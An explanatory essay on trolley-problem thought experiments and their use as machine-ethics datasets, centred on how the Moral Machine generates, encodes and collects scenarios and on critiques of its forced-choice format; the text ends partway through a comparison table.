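# Trolley-problem datasets and machine ethics: what the scenarios capture and what they leave out

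## Trolley problems and the idea of teaching a machine ethics from examples

A trolley problem is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley, or tram, will kill several people unless someone steps in, and stepping in will kill someone else. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s, and psychologists have run experiments with them since about 2001. In the 2010s computer scientists began to turn them into large datasets. They generated variations on the story, asked people which option they would choose, and used the answers to train or test computer models. The best-known collection, the Moral Machine, holds about 40 million decisions about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes.

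A trolley-style dilemma is a described situation in which the respondent must choose between two options that each harm someone. A scenario is one specific dilemma as presented to a respondent or a model. An outcome is what happens to everyone in the scenario if the respondent chooses a given option.

### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

The trolley problem originated in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which the English philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) examined a principle from Catholic ethics that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. She compared two cases. In the first case, rioters hold five hostages and threaten bloodshed unless a judge punishes someone for a crime. The culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the five only by framing and executing an innocent man. In the second, the driver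 of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die.

Foot began with a pilot choosing where to crash, then swapped in the tram "to make the parallel as close as possible" with the framing of an innocent man. Both cases weigh one life against five, yet most of us would steer the tram towards the one man and be appalled at the framing. Since the numbers match, something else must explain the difference, and that explanation is a candidate for a moral principle.

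Double effect offers an explanation. The driver does not need the man on the track to die, and would have no reason to kill him if he found a foothold on the tunnel wall, whereas the judge's plan fails unless the innocent man dies. Foot once found this convincing, but by 1967 she preferred a different explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver must injure either five people or one, so he should injure one. The judge would injure one man to help five, which the stricter duty forbids. Foot compared the two explanations using a case where they give different answers. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. No one intends the sixth patient's death, so double effect gives no reason to stop. Making the gas still seems wrong,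 and the stricter duty not to injure people explains why.

Hallvard Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays, that the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in a 1976 paper. She also raised a problem for Foot's answer by replacing the driver with a passenger. Thomson (1985) replaced the passenger with a passer-by in a *Yale Law Journal* article, also titled *The Trolley Problem*, and that version became standard under the name Switch. In Switch, you are strolling beside the track. The driver has seen five workmen ahead, braked, found that the brakes do not work, and fainted. You can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman.

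A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody. The bystander therefore chooses between injuring one person and failing to help five, as does a surgeon who could cut up a healthy patient and share out his organs among five dying ones (Transplant). Under Foot's rule, throwing the switch and operating are both wrong. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch but the surgeon may not operate, so the rule could not be the whole explanation.

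Thomson used a case called Loop to argue that "using" someone also fails to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not kill his patient. By her test, you use the one person if you could not save the five had he vanished just before you acted. The surgeon in Transplant therefore uses his victim, while the bystander in Switch does not. In Loop, the side track curves round and rejoins the main line, and the trolley would hit the five from the other side if the lone workman's heavy body did not stop it. The bystander now needs the workman, but Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference, so she concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley.

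In Footbridge, which Thomson called Fat Man, there is no switch. You are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large man. Five workmen are on the line beyond, and the only way to stop the trolley is to shove the man over the railing into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said that this would be wrong. Her 1985 explanation was that the bystander in Switch makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and does so by means that do not in themselves violate anyone's rights. If the trolley miraculously missed the lone workman, throwing the switch would not have wronged him, whereas pushing a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt.

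| Case | Does the agent turn an existing threat onto the one? | Does the agent need the one in order to save the five? | Do the means themselves violate the one's rights? | Thomson's judgement in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | yes | no | no | permissible |
| Loop | yes | yes | no | permissible |
| Footbridge | yes | yes | yes | wrong |
| Transplant | no | yes | yes | wrong |

In every row, five people live and one dies, so the number of deaths doesn't distinguish Switch from Footbridge. Lillehammer describes a trolley problem, in the philosophers' sense, as a comparison between two cases with equal harms that most people judge differently, so a single dilemma is only half of one.

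The judgements used as premises were open to dispute. Thomson later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may throw the switch. Elizabeth Anscombe, in a reply printed straight after Foot's essay, challenged a case Foot had treated as obvious. A doctor has a drug that can save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. Foot thought the doctor must save the five. Anscombe saw nothing wrong in saving the one, because none of the five could say that the drug was owed to him in particular.

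Disagreements like this bring out the distinction between descriptive claims, about what people choose or judge, and normative claims, about what ought to be done. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, applies this distinction to the trolley literature. It treats why the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate as a normative question, and why people judge this way as a psychological one. The notes interpret Foot as starting from the psychology and working towards principles, and Thomson as interested only in the normative question. On either approach, getting from a judgement to a principle takes an argument, which a survey answer does not provide.

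### Rules or examples

Machine ethics is the attempt to make a system's decisions morally acceptable. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) focus on how machines behave towards people, and distinguish this from the older field of computer ethics, which deals mostly with how people use computers.

One approach is to write the ethics in. A programmer picks a moral theory and turns it into a procedure, which researchers call working top-down. The simplest candidate is a form of utilitarianism that compares actions by the pleasure and displeasure they cause. For each action the program computes

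total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

where the sum runs over everyone affected, and it recommends the action with the highest total. If intensity runs from −2 to 2 and duration is in days, an even chance of making one person miserable (−2) for ten days contributes −10. Other researchers have programmed Kant's categorical imperative, the laws of war and traffic law. Some have even formalised the doctrine of double effect, according to Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field.

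The alternative is a bottom-up approach, in which the system is shown cases that have already been judged and finds the pattern itself. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), another survey, describes the underlying assumption that a machine can learn how to act if it receives enough correctly labelled data. Correct labels are harder to establish for ethical cases than for pictures of cats, and establishing them is most of the problem.

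Early work relied mostly on rules, though a few systems combined rules with examples. Anderson and Anderson built one such system for cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind. They chose three duties in advance (respect the patient's autonomy, do no harm, do good), scored each option on how far it satisfied or violated each duty, and supplied the answers they believed ethicists agreed on. The software then worked out a principle for cases in which the duties conflict. The balance has since shifted away from rules. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of systems that learn by trial and reward, found a trend towards following no particular moral theory. The source of the examples has also changed. One project of the 1990s used about 400 ethical cases with published analyses by professional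 engineers, whereas most datasets now record the judgements of the general public, according to Zhong and colleagues.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents a system called Delphi, gives a political as well as a technical reason for preferring the public's examples to an expert's rules. The political reason is that scientists who chose the rules would be imposing their own values, which is not a proper role for scientists alone. Learning from people at large is meant to avoid this, provided the set of examples is large and carefully curated. But whoever curates the examples decides what to ask and whom to ask, and those decisions also involve values. Anderson and Anderson worried that a machine that learned no principles could not justify even its correct answers, and would have little to go on in a situation its designers did not foresee.

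### Learning from labelled cases

The usual technique for learning from judged examples is supervised learning. Someone collects inputs and pairs each one with a label, the answer the model should give. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the labels. If training goes well, the model also gives sensible answers to inputs that were not in the training data.

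The philosopher Marcello Guarini built a small example, a neural network that classifies stories about two people, Jack and Jill. One of them kills the other or allows the other to die, from one of a handful of motives and with one of a handful of consequences. Each phrase goes in as a string of numbers, and the network produces a single output, for which the target is 1 if the action is permissible and −1 if it is not. Suppose the training cases include these two:

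- Input: Jill kills Jack in self-defence. Label: 1.
- Input: Jack kills Jill for money. Label: −1.

After many such cases, training stops and the numbers inside the network stay fixed. The trained model then receives a new input, "Jack kills Jill in self-defence". Its output is its prediction, which will be near 1 if the model has learned to use self-defence and ignore the names. In simulations published in 2013, Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 others for testing.

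The training procedure does not check whether the labels are right. Guarini trained the network to treat allowing someone to die as permissible when it frees a person from an imposed burden, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. That combination is contested in the abortion debate, and Guarini stated explicitly that the aim was to study how cases resemble one another, not to take a side. With the opposite labels, the same procedure would have pushed the network towards the opposite answers. A model trained this way supports a descriptive claim about whoever supplied the labels, but a normative claim requires a separate reason to trust the labels.

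### Cars, and the convenience of two options

For most of its history the trolley problem had no engineering use, but self-driving cars seemed to change that. A human driver in a crash reacts in an instant, and few people would call that reaction a policy. A self-driving car's software is written or trained beforehand, and the same software may run in thousands of cars. If a collision is unavoidable and the software can still affect who gets hurt, someone has in effect answered a trolley question in advance.

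In June 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published an article on this problem in *Science*. The same month, Rahwan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two crash outcomes and asked them to choose one. The German government appointed an ethics commission on automated driving that year. The commission accepted that such dilemmas can arise, but held that a choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation and cannot be clearly standardised. Philosophers also disagreed about how close the parallel is. In his chapter in Lillehammer's collection, Sven Nyholm argues that the comparison is useful partly because the differences between a trolley case and a car crash help to show what matters in the crash.

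The two-option dilemma produces data that are easy to collect and analyze. Every respondent faces the same question and gives one of two answers, so there is no long text to interpret. A designer can replace an old man with a girl while keeping everything else the same, and a computer can generate millions of such variations. Some of this convenience comes from stipulating that both outcomes are certain and that no third option exists. Foot remarked in 1967 that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die. The legal scholar Barbara Fried has criticized the influence of such schematic cases, with their few actors and fixed outcomes, on moral philosophy.

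The move from philosophy to data also changed which details vary between scenarios. Foot and Thomson kept the numbers at five and one and changed how the one person came to die. The Moral Machine varies who the victims are and mostly keeps the manner of death the same, with a car hitting either people or a barrier.

Researchers use the resulting records in two ways. They can train a model on them, so that people's choices shape its behaviour. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues did this in 2018 with Moral Machine data, proposing that a model of society's choices could serve as a fallback where principles do not settle a case. Researchers can also put the scenarios to a model built in some other way, such as a chatbot, and compare its answers with a standard. In their survey, Zhong and colleagues distinguish using the records as the source of a system's ethics from using them to evaluate it,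 and they separate evaluation against a moral theory from evaluation against what people say. A careless answer in the records has a small effect on the behaviour of a model trained on them, but in testing it leads researchers to mark down a model that answered well or pass one that answered badly. Some critics doubt that dilemmas of this kind make good tests at all.

To turn a philosopher's pair of stories into a file of 40 million choices and use it to teach a machine ethics, people have to decide what to vary, what to record about each outcome, which answers to allow, whom to ask, what sort of model to fit, and what to do when respondents disagree. How much can a machine learn about ethics from these records, and how much was lost before the first respondent made a choice?

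## Turning a dilemma into a row of data

In the Moral Machine, the choice of what to vary between scenarios largely determined what the data would record. The website built its scenarios from a short list of parts, and those parts became columns in the data file.

### How the Moral Machine generates a scenario

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. One picture showed what would happen if the car stayed on course, the other showed what would happen if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each scenario had two groups of one to five characters, and each outcome killed everyone in one group and spared the other. The site also had icons for injury and for an unknown fate, but only in a separate mode where visitors designed their own scenarios.

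Each character is one of 20 types, which the data file lists in this order: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, an old man, an old woman, a boy, a girl, a homeless person, a large woman, a large man, a criminal, a male executive, a female executive, a female athlete, a male athlete, a female doctor, a male doctor, a dog and a cat. Visitors saw them as small drawings. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* mentions figures with a cane, a stroller and a bag of stolen money. A button below each picture opened a written description.

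A session consists of 13 scenarios. In one, the generator picks any characters in any numbers. The other twelve cover six dimensions, with two scenarios for each, and the generator fills the two groups in these scenarios according to a rule.

| Dimension | Rule for filling the two groups | Distinct pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | pets against the same number of humans | 193,038 |
| Social status | lower-status characters against the same number of higher-status ones | 58,547 |
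| Gender | female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | younger characters against older ones of the same sex | 461 |
| Fitness | less fit characters against fitter ones of the same sex | 461 |
| Number | a group against the same group plus at least one more character | 1,168,629 |

These totals come from counting combinations. For age, there are six possible match-ups: boy against man, girl against woman, man against old man, woman against old woman, boy against old man, and girl against old woman. A group has at most five members, so the generator in effect fills five slots, each with one of the six match-ups or nothing. The order of the slots doesn't matter, so the number of combinations is (7 + 5 − 1 choose 5) = 462. Removing the one in which every slot is empty leaves 461.

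The generator then sets three more attributes at random: which group dies if the car does nothing (two possibilities), whether both groups are on foot or one is in the car (three, since either group can be the passengers), and whether the pedestrians cross legally, illegally or with no signal (three). Multiplying the 1,421,927 pairs of groups by 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 gives 25,594,686 scenarios. When both groups are on foot and there is a signal, one group always has a green light and the other a red light, so visitors never had to choose between two groups that were both crossing illegally.

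The number dimension accounts for 21 million of the 26 million possible scenarios (82 per cent), and age for only 8,298. Every session includes two scenarios from each dimension, so each age scenario receives far more answers on average than each number scenario. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) lists age dilemmas that drew more than 11,000 answers each. The number dimension received roughly six million answers in total, an average of less than one per scenario.

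The rule for number also departs from the classic trolley cases, in which the one person is not among the five. In the Moral Machine's number scenarios, the larger group contains the same characters as the smaller one, plus others. If the smaller group is a doctor and a boy, the larger might be a doctor, a boy and two women. Choosing to spare the larger group shows that someone values the extra lives, but not how they weigh those lives against youth or status. In the other five dimensions, the groups are equal in size. Only the random scenario, one in thirteen, can set one girl against three old men. Estimating that trade-off from the other twelve requires assuming that a group's value is the sum of its characters' individual values.

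### One case written out

Agrawal and colleagues give this example. An empty car is heading for a girl, an old woman and a dog, who are crossing illegally. If it stays on course, it kills all three; if it swerves, it kills an infant, a woman and a dog, who are crossing legally. None of the six rules yields this mix of characters, so only the random draw could produce this scenario.

The data file has two rows for each scenario, one per outcome, and 41 columns. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), which accompanies a study that put such scenarios to chatbots, explains the columns one by one. Three of them describe the situation:

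- Intervention is 0 if these characters die when the car stays on course, and 1 if they die when it swerves.
- Barrier is 1 if these characters are passengers, and 0 if they are pedestrians.
- CrossingSignal is 0 if there is no signal, 1 if they are crossing legally, and 2 if they are crossing illegally.

The last 20 columns count the characters of each type. With the three situation columns placed first, the case becomes two lists of 23 numbers:

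- Stay: 0, 0, 2, followed by 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0
- Swerve: 1, 0, 1, followed by 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0

The 1s among the character counts stand for the old woman, the girl and the dog in the first list, and the woman, the baby and the dog in the second.

Another column, Saved, holds the respondent's answer. If the respondent tells the car to swerve, the first row gets a 1 and the second a 0. On the website, people clicked on the picture of the characters who would die, so the coding in the file is the reverse of their clicks. A researcher who confused the two would train a model to spare the characters that respondents had chosen to sacrifice. Most of the other columns record details such as the respondent's country, the type of device, and the side of the screen on which each outcome appeared.

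The "Man" column is also easy to misread, because it counts only plain adult men, not male doctors. In the site's early months, its makers forgot to store which dimension each scenario belonged to, and later had to infer it from the characters. This inferred label is unreliable for random scenarios that happen to fit one of the six rules.

The crossing signal needs care because its codes are labels, not amounts. A model that multiplies each code by a weight would give illegal crossing (2) twice the effect of legal crossing (1). Recoding the three states as −1, 0 and 1 puts "no signal" halfway between legal and illegal, but respondents did not always treat it that way. Agrawal and colleagues looked at choices between a man and a woman. When the car was heading for the man, respondents spared him 19 per cent of the time if there was no signal, while the average of the rates for legal and illegal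 crossing was 39 per cent. When it was heading for the woman, the two figures were 51 and 50 per cent. A single column for the signal cannot capture this, because the effect of a missing signal depends on who is in the car's path.

### The same case in other encodings

Researchers rarely feed the Moral Machine data to a model unchanged. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) stays fairly close to the original file. It describes each outcome by 22 features: whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, the legality of their crossing, and the 20 character counts. It then adds the total number of characters as a 23rd. Its model learns a weight for each feature and scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

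Raw counts keep all 20 types apart, so the model can value a female doctor and a female executive quite differently. The total, however, adds nothing to a model of this kind. Write n₁, n₂ and so on for the counts, w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights, and W for the weight on the total. The characters' contribution to the score is then

Σ wᵢnᵢ + W Σ nᵢ = Σ (wᵢ + W)nᵢ.

Raising W by any amount and lowering every wᵢ by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged, so the weight on "number" means little by itself.

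The 22 features do not include whether the car stays or swerves, so a model trained on them cannot learn a reluctance to intervene. Yet intervening is all the bystander does in Thomson's Switch.

Adding up each outcome's score and comparing the two also discards whatever the groups have in common. In the worked case, for example, the two dogs cancel out. But shared characters can affect people's choices. Suppose one scenario sets a boy against an old man, and another adds an adult man to each side. The difference between the groups is the same in both scenarios, so a model that adds up counts has to treat them alike. Agrawal and colleagues found that respondents did so when the boy was crossing legally and in the car's path, sparing his side 88 per cent of the time with or without the extra men. When he was crossing illegally, they spared him 64 per cent of the time if he was alone and 52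 per cent if a man was with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for jaywalking but not an adult.

To let a model pick up such patterns, Agrawal and colleagues gave a neural network both groups at once. Its input has 42 numbers: the 20 counts for the group on the left, the 20 for the group on the right, the side the car is heading for, and the signal for the left-hand group. One number for the signal is enough because the other group's signal is always the opposite. This works only when everyone is on foot, so they left out every scenario with passengers and kept about 15.2 million answers. The encoding doesn't force a girl on the left to count as much as a girl on the right. The network has to learn that from the data, and it needs many more answers than a simpler model does.

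They also built a more readable model. Its errors suggested that respondents were sensitive to the generator's six dimensions, so the researchers added a yes-or-no feature for each, such as whether the scenario sets humans against animals. Over further rounds of correction, they kept adding combinations, such as an old person crossing illegally with the car heading for them, and the feature list grew from 22 entries to more than 200. Each entry is still readable, but the model is hard to understand as a whole.

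*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) compresses the data for each outcome from 24 numbers to 18. The original 24 cover the character types, counting those who will be saved rather than those who will die, and factors such as a red light. The paper multiplies these numbers by a matrix of zeros and ones with 18 rows and 24 columns. Each row stands for an abstract feature such as "old", "female" or "doctor", and a 1 marks every character that has it.

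In the worked case, swerving saves the girl, the old woman and the dog. The girl counts as young and female, the old woman as old and female, and the dog as non-human, so the main entries are young 1, old 1, female 2 and non-human 1. Staying saves the woman, the baby and the dog. Someone has to decide whether the baby counts as young or only as an infant, and enter a 1 or a 0 in the matrix accordingly.

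Describing characters by their features lets the model use answers about one character to learn about others. A choice involving a female doctor is evidence of how the respondent values both doctors and women, which helps when the respondent has answered only 13 questions. The drawback is that a character's value must equal the sum of the values of its features. If female and male doctors differ only in gender, and so do female and male executives, the model must assign the same gap in value between women and men in both professions. Different groups can also end up with identical lists of features. If the features record only age and gender, a boy with an old woman and a girl with an old man both become young 1, old 1, male 1, female 1.

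A more recent encoding suits transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, each of which is a list of numbers. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) uses 23 tokens for each outcome, or 46 for a scenario. It encodes the crossing signal and whether the car swerves in the same way as the characters. Each token combines 32 numbers for the type, 16 for how many there are, and 16 for which outcome they belong to. The girl in the worked case becomes "girl, one, stay", and the absent boy also gets a token, "boy, none, stay". The model learns these numbers during training.

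Because the model has a separate string for each count and does not multiply, three girls need not matter three times as much as one. It can also learn that a character matters more or less depending on who else is present. But nothing guarantees that swapping the two outcomes will reverse the answer, and in practice the model's answers were not symmetrical. Goel and colleagues therefore run it on both orders and average the results:

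p = ½ × [p(first order) + (1 − p(reversed order))].

Suppose the model assigns swerving a probability of 0.70 when the outcomes are in one order. With the order reversed, it should assign the other choice 0.30, but it assigns 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for swerving. The final figure for swerving is the average, ½ × (0.70 + 0.64) = 0.67. Before training, Goel and colleagues also kept only the 5.4 million records from people who had completed the site's optional survey.

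The simplest version of the data is in a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), which takes 200 records, merges all humans into "person", and keeps five attributes. Three attributes, one each for persons, kids and animals, record whether the second outcome harms fewer, the same number, or more than the first. The other two record whether the characters spared by each outcome were crossing legally, with "unspecified" as a third possible value.

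Take staying as the first outcome, swerving as the second, and count the baby as a kid. The worked case then becomes:

- persons: same
- kids: same
- animals: same
- those spared by staying crossed legally: yes
- those spared by swerving crossed legally: no

The row leaves out the old woman and the difference between staying and swerving. The outcomes differ only in who had the green light. Alcaraz wanted to extract rules that a person can read, and short rows make that possible. In one example, the choice is between sparing two people who cross legally and five who cross illegally. The learned rules favour the two, with the explanation that they crossed legally and that the number of children was the same either way. But the row records only that the second outcome, sparing the five, harms "less" people. It would be identical if the choice were between sparing four people and five, or one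 and five.

### Choosing features is already a moral decision

If two scenarios have the same encoding, any model has to give them the same answer, regardless of its size or how much data it has. For example, if an executive and a homeless person are both encoded as "person", a model's answers cannot favor the executive. If the encoding has a separate column for each, the model will learn whatever preference respondents showed, even if the dataset's builders disapprove of it.

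The history of the status dimension shows how much judgement goes into such columns. In the generator it was originally called "social value" and had three levels, with homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and pregnant women, executives and doctors at the top. In a footnote, Awad and colleagues explain that they meant value as widely perceived, and that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others or suggest that cars should discriminate on these grounds. For the published analysis they renamed the dimension "social status" and only compared homeless people with executives. The main article describes criminals, pregnant women and doctors as additional characters who had no link to the factors under study and mostly made the scenarios less repetitive, although the generator had used all three to build status scenarios. Their columns remain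 in the file, so anyone who trains a model on the raw counts gets a weight for "criminal".

Agrawal and colleagues added a feature to their model for preferring humans to animals. The model's predictions improved overall but went wrong when the human was a criminal, because respondents spared criminals over animals less often than they spared other people. The researchers fixed this with a separate feature for criminals against animals, which they described as dehumanising criminals "in the eyes of our model". The new feature made the model better at describing what respondents chose, but a car that used the model to decide whom to hit would give criminals less protection than other people.

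Noothigattu and colleagues use gender and profession in their model, but they ask whether such features should determine who lives and who dies. They also criticise the feature list for leaving out probabilities and degrees of harm. They think the choice of features is likely to be a major issue for any attempt to learn ethical decisions from data.

According to Awad and colleagues, the German ethics commission's rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. Deleting the columns for those features, in order to comply, stops the model from treating an old man and a boy differently. But age still influences the answers, because respondents saw the old man and the boy and chose accordingly. Once a researcher has merged the two into "person", the effect of age on those choices looks like noise, and the weight on "person" becomes an average over whichever characters the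 generator happened to draw. To keep a feature from influencing the answers, a designer has to leave it out of the scenarios.

The table below lists the morally relevant features in the Moral Machine file, together with the encodings that simplify them or leave them out.

| Feature | How the file records it | Who simplifies it or leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | one to five in each outcome | Alcaraz keeps only less, same or more |
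| Species | separate counts of dogs and cats | Alcaraz merges them into "animals" |
| Age | separate counts of babies, boys, girls, old men and old women | Alcaraz keeps children but not old people |
| Gender | male and female versions of seven types, but not of babies, homeless people or criminals | Alcaraz leaves it out |
| Fitness | counts of large people and athletes | Alcaraz leaves it out |
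| Social status | counts of homeless people and executives | Alcaraz leaves it out |
| Being a doctor, a criminal or pregnant | separate counts | Awad and colleagues leave these characters out of their status analysis; Alcaraz merges them into "person" |
| Legality of crossing | no signal, legal or illegal | Agrawal and colleagues use one number for both groups |
| Passenger or pedestrian | 1 or 0 | Agrawal and colleagues exclude scenarios with passengers; Alcaraz has no separate attribute for it |
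| Staying or swerving | 0 or 1 | Noothigattu and colleagues and Alcaraz leave it out |

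## Collecting people's choices, and what distorts them

The Moral Machine took answers from anyone who came across its website, rather than from invited participants. Between 23 June 2016 and 20 December 2017, about 2.3 million people made the 39.6 million decisions that Awad and colleagues analysed. Press coverage and social media brought in much of the traffic. *Inside the Moral Machine* describes the site as very popular on Japanese Twitter and on VK, a Russian-language network. After each session, visitors saw a summary of their choices next to the average of everyone else's, and could share it.

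### Who answered

From October 2016 the site also offered an optional survey on age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues analysed surveys from 492,921 people, about a fifth of all visitors. Nobody knows the age or gender of the rest. The respondents selected themselves twice, first by coming to the site and then by agreeing to the survey. Women were 27 per cent of those who gave their details. Most respondents had been to college, and most were in their 20s or 30s.

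With this many answers, random error is very small. Awad and colleagues found that the probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, with a standard error of 0.0008. Since respondents had to spare one group or the other, this means they spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time. The standard error measures how much the 0.49 difference would vary across repeated samples of the same sort of visitors. It doesn't measure how those visitors differ from the general public, and adding more of the same sort would not reduce that difference.

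Compared with the American Community Survey, a large official survey of the population, the Moral Machine's American sample had too many men and too many young people. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose a sample has 30 women and 70 men, and 80 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men choose to spare a certain group. The raw average is 66 per cent. If women are half the population, counting each sex equally gives 70 per cent. When the researchers reweighted the Moral Machine data by gender, age, income and education, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians.

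Reweighting can only correct for characteristics that the survey recorded. It assumes that a 25-year-old male graduate who seeks out a website about fatal car dilemmas answers as one who doesn't would, and the data can't test that.

Awad and colleagues also point out that their results fit earlier research on cultures. The closer a country is to the United States on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, the closer its participants' choices were to those of Americans (a rank correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). Random clicking could not have produced this pattern. But if the site attracted young, technically minded men everywhere, their shared leanings could shift every country's results in the same direction and leave the correlation intact. The correlation is therefore better evidence for the differences between countries than for the strength of any preference.

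The researchers concede that the sample is self-selected and that policymakers should not treat it as "the final word on societal preferences". They suggest the sample may resemble the internet-connected people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. In the accepted manuscript, they hope the project will prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

The drawings may also distort people's choices. Visitors who opened the written descriptions showed stronger preferences than those who didn't. Perhaps people who relied on the pictures sometimes failed to recognise a doctor or an executive, though people who choose to read descriptions may also differ in other ways.

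### How a forced choice creates a preference

A forced-choice question offers only two options, with no "neither", "treat equally" or "unsure". A respondent who thinks a car should ignore age must still choose whether it kills a boy or an old man, and the dataset records that answer the same way as a firm conviction.

The 75 per cent figure for age could therefore come from very different populations. In one, three-quarters of people want cars to spare the young and a quarter want them to spare the old. In another, half want cars to spare the young, and the other half think age should not count and click at random, which splits their answers evenly and again gives 75 per cent. If the people who want age ignored lean even slightly towards children, and follow that leaning whenever they have to choose, the figure could be higher still.

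The choice of scenarios also affects how large a preference appears, even if respondents' views stay the same. In the main data for gender, female characters always faced male ones. The site later added a small number of scenarios with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but the researchers left them out of the main results. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues expected that giving these scenarios equal weight would halve the measured effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase those of legality, swerving and being a passenger.

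### Letting people refuse to choose

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can choose to treat lives equally. They recruited about 3,000 people from online panels in the United States and Britain, approximately matched to each country's population, and excluded 647 who failed at least one of three attention checks. They randomly assigned 1,129 of the remaining 2,352 to a version with two options and 1,223 to a version with three. Each question dealt with a single feature. For age, the options were to program cars to kill children and save elderly people, to do the reverse, or, in the three-option version, to treat the lives of both equally.

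When people had only two options, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men. When a third option allowed equal treatment, 97.9 per cent chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray replaced "treat equally" with an option under which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). Legality was the exception, with 53.1 per cent preferring to spare people who obey the law. The third study asked 993 people to choose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, and one that also considered personal features such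 as age, gender and status. Almost 90 per cent chose the first. This too was a forced choice, and it bundled the personal features together, so it had no option for someone who wanted to protect children but not executives.

Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white victims. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want cars that discriminate by race.

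In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* printed alongside the criticism, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree that the method affects the result and that their respondents could not explicitly ask for equality. They argue, however, that respondents could still choose in ways that treated people equally. Every scenario varied at least two features, so someone who wanted cars to ignore age could decide by the crossing signal, or always keep the car on course. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have vanished from the averages. This is a fair point against the idea that the format alone produced the whole age effect. But it does not separate the two populations described above, because people who ignore age weaken the average preference and cannot be identified from it.

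They also object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's first study, which uses "kill" in the first two options but not in the third. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which is less appealing. Awad and colleagues note that the second study's more neutral wording lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

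They also published their own data from an optional survey, which showed people nine sliders, one for each feature. People could place each slider anywhere between two options, such as saving the young and saving the old, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, where the scenarios had also shown only weak preferences. For species, number, age and legality, the most common position was away from the midpoint. The sliders and scenarios clearly disagreed only on status, where respondents had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but asked for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues think these respondents would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias in their choices.

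The sliders are not neutral either. Each started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, so leaving it alone counted as agreement. At least one of the nine sliders was left untouched by two-thirds of users. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the sliders people had moved and found the same pattern, but these users were volunteers who had just made 13 or more forced choices.

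Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal" is too vague to be useful. A car that ignores whether a victim is a man or a woman still needs some other way to decide where to go. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two groups from one crash to the next. Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine questions, covering age, gender and status, each with one of these rules as the third option. Overall, respondents chose the impartial option 68 per cent of the time. They chose it most often when the rule was to stay on course (76 per cent), followed by random choice (67) and alternation (61).

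Here is how the share choosing the impartial option changed with its wording.

| Third option | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 61.1% | 92.6% |
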